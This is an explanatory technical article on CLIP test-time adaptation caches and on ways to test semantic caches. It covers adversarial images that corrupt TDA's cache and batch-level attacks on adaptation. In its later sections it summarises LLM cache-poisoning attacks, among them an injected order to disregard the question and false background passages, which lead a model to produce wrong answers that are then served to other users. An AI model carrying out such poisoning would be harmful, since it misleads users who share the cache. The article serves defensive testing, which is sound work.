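These classifiers add a small cache to CLIP, a vision-language model that places images and text in one embedding space. CLIP labels a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with those of short descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest. It needs no labelled examples of the classes, but it does much worse on pictures unlike those it learned from. One version correctly labels only about a quarter of the satellite pictures in EuroSAT, a dataset with just ten types of land use.

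### A cache of labelled examples

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, improved CLIP's accuracy without training it further. Their method stores the embeddings of a few images from each class along with their correct labels. Every stored entry then votes for its own label, and its vote counts for less the lower its similarity s to the new image:

w(s) = exp(−β(1 − s))

The final score for a class c is

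CLIP's text score for c + α Σ w(s_i)

where the sum runs over the entries labelled c. The constant β sets how quickly the votes weaken, and α sets how much the cache counts. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best settings were α = 1 and β = 5.5. An entry identical to the new image then has a weight of 1, while one with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.58 and one with a similarity of 0.5 has only 0.06.

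With 16 labelled images per class, Tip-Adapter raised accuracy from 60.3% to 62.0% on ImageNet and by 33 points on EuroSAT. The gains were smaller when the stored images came from a different source than the new ones. A cache of ImageNet photographs added 1.3 points on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of similar photographs, and 0.5 points on sketches. Giving the cache too much weight can also lower accuracy, even when every label is right. With the cache's weight, α, set to 4, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 59.1%, lower than CLIP alone.

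### A cache that fills itself

Often nobody has labelled any images of the new kind. Karmanov, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, therefore let the cache collect its own examples while the classifier is in use. Their training-free dynamic adapter, or TDA, works as follows:

1. CLIP gives each class a probability, and TDA takes the most probable class as the image's label.
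2. TDA computes the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when CLIP puts nearly all the probability on one class.
3. If the cache holds fewer than three entries with that label, TDA stores the image's embedding and label.
4. If it already holds three, the new image replaces the one with the highest entropy, provided that its own entropy is lower.
5. TDA adds the votes of the stored entries to CLIP's scores, using the same formula as Tip-Adapter.

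TDA's cache keeps the three most confident predictions so far for each label. Its stored labels are CLIP's predictions and may be wrong, whereas those in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors came from training data.

A second, negative cache stores up to two moderately uncertain predictions per class, and is meant to lower the scores of classes that an image probably doesn't belong to. Karmanov and colleagues' formulas for it contain two minus signs that cancel out, so they would raise those scores instead. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) subtracts the negative cache's votes in its formula for TDA's final score, which fits the stated purpose better. On ImageNet, either cache alone added about one point to CLIP's accuracy, and the two together added 1.5.

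### How one wrong entry changes an answer

Suppose a new satellite picture shows a river, and CLIP's text scores for "river" and "highway" are equal. The cache holds three entries, one of which is a river that CLIP confidently labelled as a highway. With α = 1 and β = 5.5, they vote like this:

| Stored picture | Stored label | Similarity to the new picture | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | River | 0.80 | 0.33 |
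| River | River | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| River | Highway | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The cache gives "river" 0.52 and "highway" 0.58, so the classifier answers "highway". An ordinary 3-NN vote would have chosen "river", the right answer, by two to one. The exponential weights let one close entry outweigh two others, which is useful if its label is right. The lead is about 0.05, so CLIP's own score would have corrected the answer if it had favoured "river" by more than that.

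TDA removes the wrong entry only after three images with the same predicted label and lower entropy have arrived. Over a long stream, TDA replaces doubtful entries with more confident ones, which helps if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. But if CLIP is most confident when it mistakes rivers for highways, a longer stream may fill all three "highway" slots with rivers.

Under distribution shift, a model's confidence often becomes a poor guide to whether it is right. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For one version of CLIP, it was 2.0% on ImageNet but 21.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard models misclassify. TDA raised these errors to 6.3% and 29.1%. These averages cover all predictions, so they don't show how many of the few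 predictions TDA stores are wrong. If one in five stored labels were wrong, and the errors were independent, about half of the classes with three entries would have at least one wrong label.

A wrong entry in TDA's cache can change the answers for nearby images, but it doesn't change the labels TDA stores later, because those come from CLIP's original scores, before the cache adjusts them. Errors feed back more strongly in methods that retrain part of the model on its own predictions, because the changed model then labels the next images.

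The cache can also become outdated when conditions change during the stream. If a camera's pictures turn from day to night and CLIP is less confident at night, the night pictures can't replace the daytime ones in the cache. The cached examples then no longer match current conditions, even if all their labels are right.

### How much do these caches help?

Despite these weaknesses, self-labelled caches usually improve accuracy. This table compares Karmanov and colleagues' results with Sheng and colleagues' later test, which ran many methods under the same conditions. Both used ViT-B/16, a larger version of CLIP. ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renderings of ImageNet's classes.

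| Test images | Karmanov: CLIP | Karmanov: TDA | Sheng: CLIP | Sheng: TDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 49.9% | 60.1% | 47.8% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9% | 64.7% | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7% | 80.2% | 74.0% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet sketches | 48.2% | 50.5% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Average of the four | 59.4% | 63.9% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
| Average of ten specialised datasets | 64.6% | 67.5% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
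| EuroSAT (one of the ten) | 50.4% | 58.0% | 42.2% | 53.3% |

The two tests gave fairly similar results on the specialised datasets, where TDA gained 2.9 and 2.6 points. On the four ImageNet variants, the average gain was 4.5 points in the first test and 1.4 in the second, mostly because of ImageNet-A. Differences in how the two teams prepared the images may explain part of this gap. Sheng and colleagues gave TDA one lightly altered view of each image. DMN, another method that stores features of past test images, gained 0.6 points on these variants with one view and 5.3 with many. The teams also used different text descriptions of the classes.

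Other methods that learn from their own predictions can fail badly without an attacker. DPE updates a prototype, or typical embedding, for each class as images arrive. Sheng and colleagues applied it to a version of CLIP trained to resist adversarial images, and accuracy on cat and dog breeds fell from 76.0% to 2.8%. Wrong predictions may have distorted the prototypes, leading to more wrong predictions, but the drop could also be due to settings chosen for ordinary CLIP. TDA raised the same model's average accuracy on the ten datasets from 36.2% to 40.0%.

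### Adversarial images in the stream

An attacker who sends images to a shared classifier can try to add wrong entries to its cache. Low entropy is a poor filter for these entries, because an attack that pushes an image towards a wrong class often makes the model confident in that class. TDA may then cache the attacker's image instead of a genuine one.

Sheng and colleagues mixed into the stream some images altered to fool CLIP, then measured accuracy on the unaltered images. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 1/255. The table shows results for the smaller ResNet-50 version of CLIP, with DMN using one view of each image.

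| Accuracy on unaltered images | CLIP | TDA, ordinary stream | TDA, mixed stream | DMN, ordinary stream | DMN, mixed stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten datasets | 55.9% | 58.1% | 56.5% | 57.5% | 55.6% |
| EuroSAT | 23.1% | 33.3% | 23.1% | 35.8% | 14.8% |

On average, TDA lost most of its advantage over CLIP but remained slightly better. On EuroSAT it lost all of that advantage, and DMN did far worse than using no cache. EuroSAT accounts for nearly two thirds of TDA's average loss; on the other nine datasets, the loss averaged about 0.6 points. One likely reason for the larger loss on EuroSAT is that it has ten classes, so TDA's positive cache holds at most 30 entries, which influence the answers for thousands of images.

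Sheng and colleagues suspect that the methods stored some of the altered images. Those images were made to fool CLIP, so an attack designed to corrupt the cache could do more damage. Under TDA's replacement rule, three malicious images would fill every cache slot for one label if their predictions were more confident than those for any genuine image. They would change the predictions for other users' images only if their embeddings were close to those images' embeddings.

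### Attacks through a shared batch

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack on methods that adapt the network itself instead of keeping a cache. These methods process images in batches and use batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch's average from each internal value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The other images in a batch can therefore change the result for an unaltered image.

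Suppose a batch has 190 ordinary images whose values at one point in the network average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If an attacker adds ten images with a value of 20, the batch's average rises to 1 and its standard deviation to about 4.5. Normalizing with these statistics changes an ordinary image's value of 1 to 0, whereas without the attack it would have stayed at 1.

The attacker searches for malicious images X that minimise

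L(f(x; θ*(X)), y)

where x is the victim's image, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, and θ*(X) is the network after it has adapted to the batch. The loss L is small when the network gives x the label y. Wu, Jia and colleagues tested six adaptation methods with batches of 200 images. The datasets contain ordinary photographs with added noise, blur or other damage.

| Dataset | Malicious share of the batch | Victim's image gets the chosen wrong label |
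|---|---|---|
| Damaged ImageNet | 2.5% | 58–81% |
| Damaged ImageNet | 5% | 93–99% |
| Damaged ImageNet | 10% | 100% |
| Damaged CIFAR-10 | 5% | 23–26% |
| Damaged CIFAR-10 | 20% | 83–93% |

The attacker can instead try to harm everyone's results. In tests of three methods on damaged ImageNet images, the error rate on other people's images rose from 43–48% to 70–79% when 10% of the inputs were malicious. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, it rose from about 11% to 27–28% when 20% were malicious.

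These figures assume an attacker who knows the network's parameters, can see the other images in the batch, and can make the malicious images look like anything. When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, which is hard to see, the attacker needed 32 images, or 16% of the batch, for nearly certain success on ImageNet. TDA handles one image at a time and never changes the network, so this attack doesn't apply to it directly. But a wrong entry in TDA's cache can mislead the classifier for much longer than this attack does when only the batch averages change, because that harm ends with the batch.

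An attacker may want to harm only the target, because a general drop in accuracy might alert the operator. A version of Wu, Jia and colleagues' attack designed for this still succeeded more than 75% of the time on damaged CIFAR-10 images when 20% of the data was malicious, while accuracy for other people fell by only about two points. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that misleads the model only about images carrying a particular mark. Predictions for other images look normal, and the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the training data.

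One defence is to mix the batch's averages with those from training, which the attacker can't change. With 60% of the weight on the training averages and a network trained to resist attacks, the attack's success on ImageNet fell to about 20% when 10% of the images were malicious. Attacks with more malicious images could still succeed. *MedBN* (2024), which proposes another defence, mainly considers an attacker who knows the defence and even the correct labels of the images in the batch. Defences for self-labelled caches should be tested against an equally well-informed attacker.

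### Choosing better entries

TDA limits each predicted label to three entries, so a common class can't crowd out the rest. But if CLIP never predicts "river", that class has no entries, and the "highway" entries may come from images of rivers. A cache can therefore look balanced and still represent the real classes badly.

Newer methods try to make the cached entries more reliable. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) selects entries more carefully and adjusts the boundaries between classes as conditions change. In *Mitigating Cache Noise in Test-Time Adaptation for Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that wrong labels make similarity matching highly sensitive to outliers. They combine a more reliable cache with a model of how each class is distributed, so that an answer depends less on individual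 entries.

*Towards Purified Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with images with several objects. Its method checks whether predictions for the whole image agree with those for parts of it, and averages the stored features of each class. When the cache is full, the method replaces the entries with the highest entropy, much as TDA does. The agreement check could catch a label that came from a misleading background, but not a mistake CLIP makes on both the whole image and its parts.

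*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces the cache with one prototype per class, which accumulates information from past images. In a plain average of 100 images, one misclassified image has only 1% of the weight. But averaging gives much less protection against repeated mistakes. If 40 of the 100 images classified as "highway" actually show rivers, the prototype will lie partway between the highway and river images.

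Across ten specialised datasets, the prototype method was 69.4% accurate, compared with 68.0% for TDA and 65.6% for CLIP. On ImageNet, it ran at 92% of CLIP's speed, while TDA ran at 50%. Karmanov and colleagues measured TDA at about 75% of CLIP's speed in their own tests, and Sheng and colleagues measured it at about 95%, so the size of the speed advantage depends on the test setup.

All these methods still check CLIP's labels mostly against CLIP's own output. Running CLIP on the same image again would produce the same label, so catching a confident mistake requires an outside check. Even a few human labels can help a great deal. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, Tip-Adapter gained 33 points on EuroSAT from 160 labelled satellite pictures, while TDA, without human labels, gained 16 points in Karmanov and colleagues' test and 7 in Sheng and colleagues'.

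## What tests reveal these weaknesses?

Each of the four ways a lookup can fail calls for a different outside check:

| Failure | Test | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker moves a query to a wrong entry | Search for the smallest change that alters the answer | That the system is safe, unless the search is exact |
| An attacker plants an entry | Plant entries in a private copy, then ask the target questions as other users would | What an attacker with a better method could do |
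| The index misses the nearest entry | Compare its results with an exact search | Whether the nearest entry has the right answer |
| The nearest entry doesn't fit the question | Have people check a random sample of hits on later traffic | How the cache will do after the next change |

### Why a failed attack proves little

Most attacks other than the exact attack on 1-NN are heuristic, so they may miss a change that works.

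A cache can look much safer than it is when it is tested with a weak attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried two attacks on the same cloud caches. Their genetic algorithm got 12.4% of victims' questions to match a planted entry on AWS and 15.2% on Azure, while CacheAttack-1 got more than 80% on both. An operator who tested AWS with only the genetic algorithm would have concluded that about seven in eight attacks fail.

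Some simple checks can show that an attack is broken. Its success rate shouldn't fall when the limit on changes is raised, because a larger limit still allows every smaller change. With no limit, an attack on a classifier should always succeed, since the attacker could submit a copy of an input that already gets another label. Passing these checks shows only that the attack works in easy cases. A harder check is to run it where the size of the smallest successful change is known exactly, as Sitawarin and Wagner did with 1-NN.

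Random noise is a much weaker test than even a poor attack. Suppose an MNIST image is 1.5 away from a flat boundary where the answer changes, which is about the average distance for 1-NN. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary needs a change of length 1.5. A random change spreads over all 784 pixels, and typically only about 1/28 of its length points towards or away from the boundary, so even a random change of length 15 would cross it only about once in 400 tries. Noise is a fair test of how a lookup handles blurry cameras or careless typing, but it is almost useless for testing how the lookup handles an attacker who is looking for the boundary.

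### Counting every attempt

An operator can test whether an attacker could plant entries by filling a private copy of the cache with real stored questions, sending the attack messages, and then asking the target questions in wordings the attacker hasn't seen. The attack succeeds if the model responds to an attack message with the intended wrong answer and a target question then retrieves that answer.

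Liang and colleagues report these two steps separately. They sent 500 messages for CacheAttack and for each form of semantic cache poisoning, the attack developed by Wu, Wang and colleagues. The table shows the results with no defence. The last column is the product of the two rates.

| Attack | Produced the intended answer | Of those, matched the victim's question | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheAttack | 95% | 80% | 76% |
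| Order to disregard the question | 73% | 95% | 69% |
| Direct instruction | 33% | 91% | 30% |
| False background | 22% | 97% | 22% |

CacheAttack succeeds more often over all attempts than the instruction to ignore the question, although the instruction looks more dangerous when judged by matches alone. False background passages have the highest match rate but the lowest overall success rate.

A test report should give both the overall success rate and the match rate among messages that produced the intended answer. The overall rate can understate the risk, because an attacker can see from the model's reply whether a message produced that answer and retry if it didn't. With false background passages, the attacker would need four or five messages on average to get a usable one, which would then match 97% of the time. But each failed message may leave a harmless entry that the victim's question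 matches instead, so retrying can make the attack less likely to succeed.

Papers also use the same name for different measures. Liang and colleagues' "injection success rate" covers only whether the model gave the intended answer, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues' also requires that the attack reached the victim. CacheAttack's 95% in one paper is therefore not comparable with its 81.1% in the other, and the comparable figure is 76%.

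Optimising a message can make it more likely to get past a defence but less likely to produce the output the attacker wants. In one of their tests of LaCache, Liang and colleagues used messages that asked for a correct answer followed by a false statement. Without optimised text, 97% of 200 messages produced this combination, and 15.5% of those got past the defence. With optimised text, only 33.5% produced it, but 50.7% of those got through. Optimised text therefore roughly tripled the success rate among messages that produced the combination, but the rate across all messages rose only from 15% to 17%, a difference of about four messages.

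The count also depends on what the tester counts as harm. Liang and colleagues read all 34 successful answers from the optimised version and found that 29 gave the complete correct answer before the false statement, which often contradicted it. A reader might notice the contradiction, or stop reading before reaching it. The tester should decide how to classify such answers before seeing the results.

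The result of a planting test also holds only for the kind of attacker simulated. All 200 optimised messages matched their targets on the embedding model used to create them, but only 23% to 65% did on four other models. An operator can get a cautious estimate by giving the test attacker access to the real embedding model.

### Comparing the index with exact search

An exact search for 1,000 queries over a million 768-dimensional entries takes about 770 billion multiplications, which a server can do in minutes. Loh and Lee point out that rescoring only the entries the index returned can remove false neighbours but can't reveal missing ones.

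The operator should look at the results for each query as well as the average. Loh and Lee cite a test in which DiskANN had an average recall of 0.9 but found none of the ten nearest neighbours for 4.8% of queries.

Measuring how much farther away the returned entries are than the true nearest ones can also hide failures. In one collection that Loh and Lee examined, for 92% of queries, the 100 nearest entries all lay within 1.1 times the distance of the nearest one. For those queries, an index could miss the nearest entry every time and still pass a test that allowed 10% extra distance.

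For a cache, the most useful comparison is between the final decisions made with the approximate index and those made with exact search. The operator counts how often the two give different answers, or how often one gives a hit and the other a miss. Loh and Lee ran a similar check on database queries that list the five most common tags among the results. With indexes tuned to an average recall of 0.99, the list differed from the exact one for up to 27% of queries.

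Accuracy checks need repeating as the store changes. Loh and Lee note that updates can make clustering indexes less accurate over time, so Oracle advises its database users to check accuracy and rebuild their indexes.

### Questions that differ by one word

Pairs of questions that differ by one decisive word test whether the cache notices when a stored answer no longer fits. An operator can build them as follows:

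1. Take a real question from the log and list the details that determine its answer, such as the action, the product, the date or the direction of change.
2. Change one of these details and nothing else.
3. Write another version that changes as many words as possible but keeps every detail.
4. Have someone who knows the subject answer all three, to confirm that only the question with the changed detail needs a new answer.

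| Stored question | Should hit | Should miss |
|---|---|---|
| How do I delete a branch? | What's the way to get rid of a branch? | How do I rename a branch? |
| Can I eat before the blood test? | Is food allowed ahead of having my blood taken? | Can I eat after the blood test? |
| Which plans include phone support? | On what plans could I ring someone for help? | Which plans exclude phone support? |

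The cache should get credit only if it handles both new questions correctly. Otherwise a cache that always hits or never hits would score 50%. Choosing pairs because one embedding model confuses them would make rival models look better than they are, so the tester should avoid this too.

Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, drew difficult pairs from PAWS, an existing dataset of sentences with nearly the same words in a different order. The order can change the meaning, as in "a train from Leeds to York" and "a train from York to Leeds". Baral and colleagues warn that some of the automatically generated labels in PAWS are wrong, so a person should check any pairs taken from it.

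As with the PayPal test, failures on such pairs show which details the cache overlooks, but not how often those details matter in ordinary traffic.

### Splitting by time, subject and user

Testers often split a log at random, tuning the threshold on one part and testing on the other. This makes the test too easy. If each question appears in the log in five wordings and a random 80% of the log is used for tuning, a test question has a 99.8% chance of having at least one of its other four wordings in the tuning set. The test would therefore not measure how the cache handles unfamiliar questions.

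Removing duplicates doesn't entirely prevent overlap between training and test sets. Baral and colleagues kept the two sets separate and removed exact duplicate pairs within each, but a reworded question could still appear in both.

Three other splits each test a different kind of change:

- **Time.** The operator tunes on January to June and replays July in its original order. Repeated questions should stay in, because a cache depends on them. If the result is worse, the cause could be new questions, new wording or outdated answers.
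- **Subject.** The operator leaves every question about one product out of the tuning set. This shows whether the threshold suits unfamiliar material, though a new product may differ more from the old ones than they do from each other.
- **User.** The operator leaves out everything from some customers. This shows whether the threshold depends on the habits of the people whose questions set it. It can't show how an entirely new kind of customer will write.

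### Picking the right candidate

Even with a good split, a test on prepared pairs does not measure retrieval. The tester gives the model a new question and one stored question to score, whereas in service the cache must first pick the best entry from the whole store.

Suppose someone asks "How do I get a deleted repo back?" The question has a similarity of 0.86 to its proper match, "How do I restore a deleted repository?", and 0.89 to "How do I delete a repository?" With a threshold of 0.8, a test that compares the question only with its proper match counts a success, but the cache returns the instructions for deleting because that question scores higher.

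Baral and colleagues tested both situations on 74,265 prepared pairs, 45% of which were true matches. They scored the pairs alone by PR-AUC, the area under a plot of precision (the share of accepted pairs that truly match) against recall (the share of true matches accepted) as the threshold falls. To simulate service, they put all the candidate questions in one cache, retrieved the closest 50 for each query and returned the best. They scored this test with a new measure, P-CHR AUC, which is the area under a plot of the precision of these hits against the hit rate.

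They tested nine embedding models and ten rerankers, including these:

| Model | Prepared pairs (PR-AUC) | Simulated service (P-CHR AUC) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangCache-Embed-v3, embedding model | 0.833 | 0.445 | 53% |
| BGE-base, embedding model | 0.660 | 0.372 | 56% |
| ColBERTv2.0, reranker | 0.515 | 0.403 | 78% |
| GTE-Reranker | 0.712 | 0.390 | 55% |
| LangCache reranker v1, trained to rank | 0.824 | 0.353 | 43% |
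| LangCache reranker v1, trained to classify | 0.816 | 0.290 | 36% |
| LangCache reranker v2, trained to classify | 0.748 | 0.171 | 23% |

The reranker rows are averages over all nine embedding models. ColBERTv2.0 had the lowest score of any reranker on prepared pairs and the highest in simulated service. An operator choosing by the pair test would have picked a LangCache reranker, which scored lower in simulated service than the embedding models averaged without a reranker (0.383). Training on 38 times as much data didn't help either kind of LangCache reranker.

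Part of the drop is unavoidable. If a share p of the questions have a true match, a perfect cache has a precision of 1 until its hit rate reaches p. Beyond that, every extra hit is wrong, and precision at a hit rate c is p/c. The area is

p + p ln(1/p) = p(1 − ln p)

which is 0.81 for p = 0.45. Even a perfect cache would therefore lose 0.19. LangCache-Embed-v3 lost 0.39, so about half its loss was avoidable in principle.

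The same formula limits how far these scores can be compared. If only 10% of questions had a match, a perfect cache would score 0.33. Baral and colleagues recommend comparing deployments by the share retained, but a perfect cache's share would also fall, from 81% to 33%.

They attribute the avoidable loss to where a model's scores lie relative to the threshold. But their measure depends only on the order of the scores, so squeezing them into a narrow band can't lower it. Accordingly, recalibrating the four LangCache rerankers changed nothing. The choice of candidate seems a more likely cause. The v1 reranker trained to classify scored 0.435 when LangCache-Embed-v3 supplied two candidates and 0.337 when it supplied 50, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong entry with a high score.

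Scoring each candidate relative to the other 49 did help. With this rule, the best candidate gets a high score only if it stands out, and GTE-Reranker's average rose from 0.390 to 0.446, about the same as LangCache-Embed-v3 alone. A reranker that seems useless may therefore need a different scoring rule.

This test probably understates absolute precision. It accepted only one designated partner for each query, but the cache held the candidates for every test question and may have contained other good matches. People checking the returned answers could credit those matches. An operator also needs the precision at the threshold the cache will use, because the area under the curve includes hit rates at which nobody would run the cache.

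### How many trials?

If an operator checks 300 randomly chosen hits and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the false-hit rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is f, the chance of 300 correct hits in a row is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at f = 0.99%. In general, finding no errors in n checks gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, so establishing a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free checks. A single error in 300 raises the limit to 1.6%.

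Only questions that the cache answers count toward the sample. If it answers one question in five, the operator needs about 1,500 questions to get 300 hits. If the checkers notice only 80% of wrong answers, finding none in 300 hits supports an upper limit of 1.2% on the share of hits that are wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent. If the 300 hits were ten rewordings each of 30 questions, and the cache handled all the rewordings of a question alike, there would be only 30 independent trials and the limit would be about 10%.

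CacheAttack's results have the same problem. One trial for each of the 50 victim questions could give 86% or 88%, but not the reported 86.9%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues must have repeated or averaged the trials, but they don't say how many they ran. Their collection of 4,185 harmful requests doesn't add to the 50 victim questions.

If m trials on the same question have a correlation of r, then N trials in total are worth about

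N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For example, 20 trials on each of 50 questions, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 95 independent trials instead of 1,000. If the trials on each question always gave the same result, they would be worth only 50. A result of 43 successes in 50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 93%, which covers both versions of CacheAttack but lies far above the genetic algorithm's rate.

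### A test sequence for one cache

Suppose a software company has a shared cache of 200,000 support questions with an approximate index and a threshold of 0.8. It wants fewer than 1% of hits to be false. It can skip attacks that move a query, which harm only the sender, and test the rest in this order:

1. Set the limits for false hits and successful attacks before seeing any results.
2. Tune the cache on questions from January to June, leaving out one product and 20 customers.
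3. Send 1,000 questions from July to both the approximate index and an exact search, and count how often the cache's answer differs.
4. Write 200 sets of questions like those in the table above. Test each set with only the original question stored, then with the changed question stored as well, to see whether the cache picks the right one.
5. Replay July in order and draw 300 hits at random. Have support staff check the answers against the current documentation, without seeing the similarity scores. Check separate samples for the omitted product and customers.
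6. In a private copy, try to plant wrong answers to 100 target questions, using both plain and optimised messages. Ask each target question in five wordings written by people who haven't seen the attack. Record the success rate per message, per usable message and per target question.
7. If the cache has a defence, repeat step 6 with an attacker who knows how it works.

Suppose step 5 turns up three wrong answers in 300. The false-hit rate could then be as high as 2.6%, so the company raises the threshold until all three questions miss. It can't use the same 300 hits to show that the new threshold meets the 1% limit, because it chose the threshold to remove those errors. It needs a fresh sample, preferably from August.
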